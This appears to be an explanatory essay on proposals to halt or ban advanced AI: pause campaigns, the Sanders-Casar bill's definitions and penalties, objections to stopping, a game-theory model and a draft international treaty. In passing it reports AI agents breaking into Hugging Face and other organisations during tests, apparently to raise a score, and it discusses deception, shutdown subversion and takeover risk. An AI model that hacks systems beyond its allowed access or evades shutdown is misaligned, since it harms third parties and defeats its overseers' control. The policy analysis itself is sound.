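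A long pause would also have to cover more activities over time. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a powerful model, and PauseAI expects that someone could eventually train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars or less. It therefore suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of new training methods and the improvement of computer hardware. Rules that at first applied to a handful of companies could eventually apply to university researchers and chip designers.

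Stop AI wants a permanent ban. In its written proposal, it argues that no experiment could show that an AI more intelligent than humans will stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. Under the proposal, governments would destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4 and create a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling a more-than-human intelligence is impossible. PauseAI's proposed pause would never end if its agency had the same membership rule. A ban could just as easily become temporary if the people judging the evidence were eager to lift it.

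Stop AI would start with a limit of 10^25 operations, the same as PauseAI's, and then lower it to 10^12. A computer that needed nearly four months to reach 10^25 would reach 10^12 in a millionth of a second. The group compares this limit to IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing computer from 2011, but its figure for Watson is a speed, not a total number of operations. Training a program to read cancer scans takes far more than 10^12 operations, so Stop AI would eventually phase out tools that PauseAI would exempt.

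### Red lines

Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. Its signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The organisers chose red lines because they consider these the least that rival states could agree on. They do not endorse a particular list, but their examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using it for social scoring, and deploying AI that poses as a human.

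Those examples restrict how a model is used, so the same model could still do a company's accounts. Others restrict what developers may build. One would forbid any system that people could not shut down at once after losing control of it. A superintelligence might well be such a system, so this red line could work as a ban on superintelligence without mentioning it. Another would forbid systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". If a chief executive's signature counts as authorisation, a company could legally continue recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 two of the call's organisers went further in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), which urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement itself.

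What a prohibition covers would depend on its wording. One example prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. It might not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not meant to release them and Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure. The organisers leave the wording to scientists and diplomats.

| Demand | What stops | For how long | Who must obey | What would end it |
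|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | AI laboratories | The date, if confidence in safety had arrived |
| 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | No date | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| PauseAI | Training general systems beyond GPT-4 | Until safe | Every UN member, by treaty | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
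| Stop AI | General-purpose AI as capable as GPT-4, including existing models | Permanently | AI companies, starting in the United States | Nothing |
| Red lines call | Chosen uses and behaviours | No date | States, and companies through national law | A new agreement |

Since the call, governments have done far more talking about AI than prohibiting. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier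 AI control call*). Mandatory testing could support a prohibition, but it does not itself prohibit anything.

The United States is the largest obstacle to a global treaty. Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Some red lines exist without such a treaty. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and the European Union's AI Act bans several uses of AI.

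In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French safety group that helps run the red lines campaign, said the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then asked countries for a global framework on AI risk within a year. That period would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline. In early December there was no enforceable global agreement, and the campaign is very likely to miss its deadline.

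### Slowing down by choice

Companies can stop without a law. Before the 2023 letter, OpenAI wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute. The signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now." OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides when a model has reached that level, and it can rewrite the framework.

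In 2023 the Future of Life Institute said it believed the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. They could agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make certain agreements that restrict competition, because customers usually suffer when firms agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly. The law has no automatic exception for firms that believe their product is dangerous.

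By September 2026, leaders of several AI companies had publicly supported slowing development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need to show that the companies actually agreed on something, since several executives can support a slowdown without promising one another anything. But the lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown.

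A waiver may be hard to get. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways for developers to stop when tests reveal dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause in certain circumstances, or share an auditor and all pause if any company's model failed its tests. Or the law could require them to run the tests and pause. The paper calls coordinated pausing promising but identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle, especially for a mutual agreement or a shared auditor, because both require competitors to promise one another to hold back. Amodei's waiver would make it safer for companies to talk, but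 any of them could still refuse to slow down, or leave the talks when a rival pulled ahead.

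## How a capability limit is written into law

A company that slows down voluntarily can decide for itself what counts as going too far, but a law has to define the limit, especially if breaking it could send the company's staff to prison. Developers must be able to tell in advance whether they would exceed the limit, and prosecutors must be able to prove that someone did.

Lawmakers could base a capability limit on the amount of computing that went into a system, how well the system performs, particular abilities that look like warning signs, or the catastrophe they fear. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 23 September 2026, uses all four. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* attributes a British bill against superintelligence to ControlAI and the Labour MP Alex Sobel.

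### What the Act would do

The Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or a system that could both devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The ban also covers any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits.

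The pause would cover "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it. This resembles drug licensing, except that the regulator gets involved before the product exists.

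The length of the pause would depend on politics. A Congress that disliked the department could refuse to fund it, which would prolong the pause. A president who disliked the pause could end it within months by hiring quickly and writing loose rules. Donald Trump, who said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would have a strong reason to do so.

The ban is very broad. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a forbidden system, even inside a company. A rule on internal deployment would have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. But "possess" could also cover a student who downloaded a forbidden model to her laptop, and "fund" could cover her university's pension scheme.

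### Counting operations

Training compute is the easiest of the four to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts by multiplying together the number of parameters, the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads in training) and six. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

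Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the Act's threshold, so the pause would not apply. With 17 trillion tokens, training would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, and the pause would apply. The extra two trillion tokens probably would not make the model dangerous. The threshold is arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, but companies still benefit from knowing what it is.

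A more serious problem is that the same amount of compute can train a more capable model every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years 10^25 operations would train a model that had once taken 3.6 × 10^26. The company in the example could stay under the limit and still train a model that would have been far over it two years earlier. Progress might be slower under a pause, because the estimate comes from years when companies were free to run large experiments. But even a threefold annual improvement would make the limit nine times weaker in two years.

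Anthropic published some evidence of this in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The 10^26 threshold in some American state laws would therefore miss them, though the Act's threshold, which is ten times lower, might still catch them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used to train these models have typically been too high, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which companies are over a threshold. An inspector would need the company's records or access to its data centres.

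Supporters of compute limits can reply that a regulator could lower the cap. To offset two years of sixfold annual improvement, it would have to cut the cap from 10^25 operations to about 2.8 × 10^23, which would change who has to obey the law. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A run at the lowered cap costs less than $400,000, which many start-ups and some university departments could afford.

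Legislators could instead try to slow the improvement in algorithms by restricting research, as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have suggested. Kaplan's statement partly supports their case, because he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need thousands of chips to discover a better algorithm, limiting the chips they can use for experiments would keep a limit on training effective for longer.

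Some increases in ability do not show up in training compute. A model may solve harder problems if it has more time to work on them, or if hundreds of copies work together, as OpenAI's agents did. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one and get some of the benefit of the larger one's training without repeating it. On the other hand, a weather-forecasting system trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would count as advanced AI, although people do not generally fear such systems.

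### Comparing AI with people

Compute is only a proxy for ability, so an alternative is to measure ability directly. The Act's first definition of superintelligence does this by comparing an AI system with humans.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The text introduced on 23 September requires a system to exceed human ability, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and to do so across "most" domains or tasks, according to Stan.

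Removing "match" considerably narrowed the definition of superintelligence. On the day of the summary, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. That term describes an AI about as able as humans across most tasks. If Brockman was right, Astra matched human performance, and the summary's wording would have permanently banned it as superintelligence. Under the introduced text, a system that only equalled people would not be superintelligent, although it could still be illegal for having a precursor trait.

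Even under the revised wording, a court would have to decide which humans to compare the system with. A frontier model can already answer questions about contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar better than the average adult, who has studied none of them. It may still do worse than a specialist in each subject, and much worse than a laboratory with a thousand specialists. A prosecutor would presumably argue for comparison with the average adult, and the defence for comparison with the laboratory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes a proposed definition of artificial general intelligence that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Congress could do the same, but it would also have to define "domain" before anyone could say whether a system was ahead in most domains.

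Another drawback is that a company can count operations before it trains a model but cannot test the model until it exists. The company's own tests may therefore reveal that it has already broken the law, which gives it good reason not to test thoroughly. Outside testers would help, and a 2025 Senate bill would have had the Energy Department set up a programme of standardised and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Even an honest tester can underestimate a model, though, because people often find ways to get better results from it months after its release.

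Anthropic has run into the difficulty of measurement with a threshold in its own safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later METR, which had studied the company with unusual access, published its own estimate of how much progress had sped up. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

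METR's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A company can sensibly become more careful because of such an estimate, but a jury could hardly use it to decide beyond reasonable doubt that the true figure was above two.

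### Defining AI by what people fear

Under the Act's second definition, which does not depend on test scores, a system counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The 3 September summary mentioned only disempowerment, and gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example.

This definition can catch dangerous systems that the human comparison would miss. An AI that was brilliant at designing viruses and hiring people to release them might well be able to destroy humanity, even if it did not beat humans in most domains. The definition also depends on a system's capabilities, not its goals. A perfectly obedient AI could therefore be illegal, even though Sanders had described superintelligence as something that could operate beyond human control.

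The legal problem is that nobody can run a test in which an AI disempowers humanity. A company would not know for certain that its system could do this until it happened, and by then there might be no court to hear the case. Before then, the company would have only the opinions of experts, who disagree very widely about the danger.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is so vague that people have to guess what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had been estimating that risk for an imaginary typical version of each crime, and the Court found that they had no reliable way to do so. It did not object to laws under which a jury judges the risk of something a person actually did. A prosecutor would argue that a trial about a particular AI system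 is acceptable for the same reason. The defence could answer that jurors in a drunk-driving case can draw on a century of road accidents, but they would have no past case of an AI system disempowering humanity to draw on.

### Precursor traits

The ban on precursor traits is meant to catch a system while there is still time to act. According to Reason, the Act defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the ability to deceive humans, to modify one's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping someone design them better. When the sponsors announced the bill,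 they also wanted to ban systems that could subvert shutdown commands.

Some fairly ordinary software has these abilities. By 2019 a poker program could deceive humans by bluffing, and it did so well enough to beat professionals. Security firms use software to break into their clients' computers, with permission, to find and fix weaknesses. Many AI agents keep notes and rewrite their own instructions, and a court might decide that this modifies their functions. Casar said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", but a model that can help design a vaccine against a virus may also be able to help someone make the virus more dangerous.

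Congress could exclude most of these cases by saying how much deception or uplift is too much. Someone would then have to measure it, which raises the problems of testing again. The words "could lead to" are even harder to define. If a court treated the six traits as examples rather than a complete list, a better long-term memory might qualify.

The table applies each part of the Act to imaginary systems. The compute rule would pause a system, and the other three would ban it.

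| System | 10^25 operations or more | Beats humans at most tasks | Has a precursor trait | Could disempower humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker program that bluffs | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coding agent, 9 × 10^24 operations, that doubles a laboratory's pace of AI research | No | Probably not | Probably | Experts would disagree |
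| Virus-design tool, 10^23 operations | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, with human help |
| Obedient AI better than people at everything, 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Probably |

### Models already in use

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the Act would outlaw AI that people use today. He cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", two of the traits the sponsors want to ban.

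GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's own figures, which show AI systems completing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

Schlangen concedes that it is debatable whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks the word "automate" settles it. However, "automate" may be the easier word to dispute. A company could reasonably argue that a system that does a quarter of the work has not automated "the process", but it would find it much harder to persuade a jury that doubling the speed of AI research is not a great acceleration. Either way, he is probably right that today's leading models have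 at least one forbidden trait. Claude models broke into three organisations during tests in 2026, so Anthropic would have trouble denying that they can hack.

Sanders and Casar may not regard this as a mistake. They think companies have already lost control of their products. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Casar as saying that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". The office presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" of technology it could not operate safely, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors think neither company has taken meaningful steps to keep its word.

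The sponsors' summary is also less strict about dangerous abilities than about superintelligence. The new department would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, but only the removal of abilities such as unauthorised hacking. A company whose model could hack might therefore be able to keep the model if it removed the ability. This is difficult, because training a model to refuse a request does not remove its ability to carry the request out. OpenAI's models still had the ability to hack beneath their safeguards, which the company had lowered before the models attacked Hugging Face. Hacking also requires much the same skill that programmers need to find and repair faults.

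Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which applies only at or above 10^25 operations, but it is harder to reconcile with the bill's ban on precursor traits, which covers systems of any size.

### Prison for recklessness

An individual who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Under the 3 September summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair for someone who sets out to build a superintelligence in secret, but a developer could also build one by accident while trying to improve a coding assistant, which doesn't happen with nuclear weapons.

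The Act would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Schlangen points out, so a developer could be convicted for building a forbidden system by accident. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if she knows about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. A prosecutor would only have to prove that the developer knew her system might turn out to be a forbidden one and had no good excuse for taking the risk.

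This partly answers the complaint about vagueness, since a researcher who had no idea of the danger could not be reckless. But many people at the leading companies have put their worries in writing. Under the Act, a prosecutor could read a jury Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. A colleague who had the same fears but kept quiet would be safer. The campaigns have depended heavily on insiders who speak openly about the risks, and this part of the law could discourage them from doing so.

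The Act's requirement for pre-development plans might reduce the problem. If a company had followed a plan the department approved, a jury would be unlikely to find the company reckless. Congress could make that protection explicit, but companies could not use it until the department existed.

Some people who would be subject to these penalties support the bill. According to Fortune, they include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Others who want strong regulation think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wants an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years. But *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus,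 2026) opposes a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone, even one with better definitions.

### A narrower ban

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, and it never had much chance of passing. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar has meanwhile become interested in a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans. But the ban he described was conditional, lasting until people had better control of the situation.

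A bill like this would not need a definition of superintelligence. It might also help a compute threshold stay useful for longer. If AI systems are doing more and more of the work of finding better training methods, limiting that work should slow the growth in what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do.

But Congress would have to define recursive self-improvement instead. When the podcast's interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Its closest equivalent to a definition is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating AI research. If Casar copied that trait into the skinny bill, the bill would face the same objection, that it outlaws tools companies already use.

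The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, draws a distinction that could help in drafting a limit. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing practice of handing research work to AI, and notes that many people reserve "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which no human needs to intervene. A ban on full automation would leave today's models legal. It would also be easy to evade, since a company could employ one person to press a button between steps.

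A ban on partial automation would need a numerical limit. If Congress had prohibited companies from letting AI do more than half of their research, Anthropic would have complied in August, at 26%, but the share had risen so steeply that it might soon have exceeded the limit. Anthropic also calculated that figure itself. At a company where AI writes nearly all the code and people choose every experiment, the AI's share could be 90% or 10%, depending on whether the company counts lines of code or decisions.

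Congress could avoid percentages by reserving certain decisions for humans. According to the primer, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the law could reserve those decisions. Few companies would be in breach when it took effect, and inspectors could check compliance by reading logs and interviewing staff. They would also have to check how long people spent on each decision, because a manager who approved 400 experiments a day, all suggested by an AI, would satisfy the wording of the law but have little control over the research.

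## The argument for stopping and the objections to it

However well Congress drafted a limit on AI, it would be worth having only if the danger justified the cost. People who want to halt frontier development make an argument with six premises:

1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody can yet reliably control it.
3. A failure of control could be irreversible.
4. Competition keeps any one company from stopping alone.
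5. Governments could stop all of them with an enforceable agreement.
6. The agreement would cost less than the risk it avoided.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the fullest version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. The argument can hold even if the danger is uncertain. Someone who gave each of the first three premises a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of an irreversible disaster at 12.5%. The institute considers even a 10% chance unacceptable. Doubts about the agreement weaken the argument more, because a failed halt could require great sacrifices without preventing the disaster.

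### The danger

The claim that superintelligence may come soon has grown stronger since November 2025, when the institute cited forecasters whose median dates for automating AI research ran from 2028 to 2033. By August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and METR has since estimated that progress has roughly doubled in speed. In November Meta's chief said that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). METR's estimate is better evidence, because Meta's chief has a commercial interest in making that claim.

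The argument for stopping assumes only that superintelligence may come soon, and after the past year it is hard to put the chance near zero. Faster research still might not produce it, because researchers may use up the easy discoveries or need more chips for their experiments than anyone can supply.

The institute doubts that anyone could control such a system, because developers can only train a model, test it and hope it behaves the same way elsewhere. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody intended them to. A sceptic can reply that the agents were trying to get a better score, not power, and that a better-sealed environment would have contained them. Both points are fair, and an accident during a test cannot prove that control is impossible. But the institute's premise is about what developers can do now, and Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for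 superintelligence.

Some companies hope that AI will do the safety research. The institute objects that the early systems would have to be either trustworthy already or safe to use even if untrustworthy, and that nobody could be confident of either. This objection is a good reason not to rely on the plan, though the plan might still work.

There is the least direct evidence for irreversible failure, because it has never happened. The institute reasons that an AI capable of disempowering people could also prevent them from switching it off or building a rival. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Those researchers are experts in building AI but have no special record of predicting its effects on society.

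*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two scenarios in which people gradually lose power as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. In both, each change makes the next one worse and there is little opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible, because people who feel threatened by a technology organise against it, and their resistance can slow or reverse a trend. His criticism does not apply to a sudden takeover, which would leave no time to organise. The campaigns against superintelligence are an example of the resistance he describes, so anyone who counts on resistance to keep people safe has a reason to hope that some of it succeeds.

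### AI as a normal technology

Other critics reject the idea of a sudden leap. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Hospitals, courts and factories take a long time to reorganise around a new tool, however good it is. The essay also distinguishes intelligence from power, arguing that a brilliant system can do little harm without access to money, machines or networks, and that people decide how much access to give it.

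On this view, governments should regulate how people use AI, because a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's lending software need different rules even if both run on the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend countering misuse through resilience, which means strengthening defences that work whatever AI an attacker has. They oppose restricting who may build powerful models, partly because relying on a few approved developers would leave the world vulnerable if one of them failed.

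The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view because slow adoption gives society time to adjust only if the harm comes from adoption, and OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure, and that the remedy, giving the agents less access, was ordinary too.

The institute also worries that some attacks may always be cheaper than defending against them, and gives biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers may strike before they do. For example, defenders might be able to fix every weakness that AI can find in a power grid's software, but attackers may exploit one before they finish.

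### Would China continue?

Companies, like the researchers Jacob Coxon described, fear that a rival will overtake them if they stop. Customers punish some kinds of carelessness. For example, a company whose AI agents break into other firms may lose business. But customers can't punish a company for a catastrophe that none of them survive, so companies have the least commercial reason to be cautious where campaigners most want caution.

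Countries face the same problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned in its statement on the Sanders bill that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). It added that a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

This objection is largely right about an American ban alone, and the institute agrees with much of it. It estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The Sanders bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, but the American ban would not depend on getting them.

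The objection is weaker against an agreement that binds both the United States and China. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten China whichever country built it. Chinese officials could also direct ITIF's complaint at the United States, whose president has rejected any global scheme to control AI.

### When stopping pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out when a selfish state would stop. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute.

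In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely scores 1. The other state scores 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If control fails, both states lose C. A state that pauses takes so much care that control never fails if it wins. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that control fails. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

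Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or neither does. If only one races, its chance rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), where σ measures technological uncertainty. At σ = 0.1, that chance is 82%.

Suppose that W is 1 and C is 5, so a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good. If both states pause, each can expect a score of 0.50. A state that races while its rival pauses can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08, so a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. But if its rival races, a state can expect −0.43 from pausing and −0.33 from racing, so it does better to race too. The table gives a state's expected score for this and two other values of C.

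| C | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival races | Race, rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Always race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Always pause |

When C is below about 1.6, both states race even though both would do better if both paused. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause, but each needs to trust the other to keep it. Above 8.9, a state should pause even while its rival races. More uncertainty makes pausing attractive at lower values of C. If σ doubles to 0.2, the upper threshold falls from 8.9 to about 2.2.

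A large American lead could make it safer for Washington to stop but harder to persuade Beijing to do the same. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice, with σ back at 0.1. The leader should pause whenever C is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but the laggard should race against a paused leader whenever C is below about 3.6.

These results depend on what leaders believe about C. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see the danger, but much of their evidence is open letters, polls and government actions from 2023 and 2024. One of those actions was Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's talk of winning superintelligence suggests that he thinks W is high and C is low.

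In the model, a paused state can also win the race eventually, with no risk of catastrophe. That seems closer to very careful development than to the halt the institute wants, which could last for decades. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including the single choice and the limit of two states, and expect that more states would make a pause harder to sustain. They also leave out verification, although a state that wants to match its rival must first find out what its rival is doing.

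### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to solve that problem for the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition that others could join. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work.

The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. The technical body could make exceptions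 for safe projects such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

These rules avoid one of the Sanders bill's difficulties. No prosecutor would have to prove that a system was close to superintelligence, because the coalition would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build one.

Next, governments would register the chips. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would report the location, type and number of chips, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared facility.

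The 16-chip limit fits the limits on training. Under the institute's assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist could therefore run small experiments unsupervised but would find it impractical to break the main limit.

Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use, or repeat a declared job to see whether the result matched. They could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so a company with slow connections could still serve customers but could not easily train a new one. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch off the AI chips.

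The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The institute thinks this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

A country that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection. If the Executive Council approved it, the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Penalties would normally begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never joined, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

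The institute accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for this. It suggests they could build up to it, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by advance notice of large training runs.

### Could anyone verify a halt?

A few companies dominate AI chip production, which makes new chips fairly easy to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The institute thinks that intelligence agencies could easily find one with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000.

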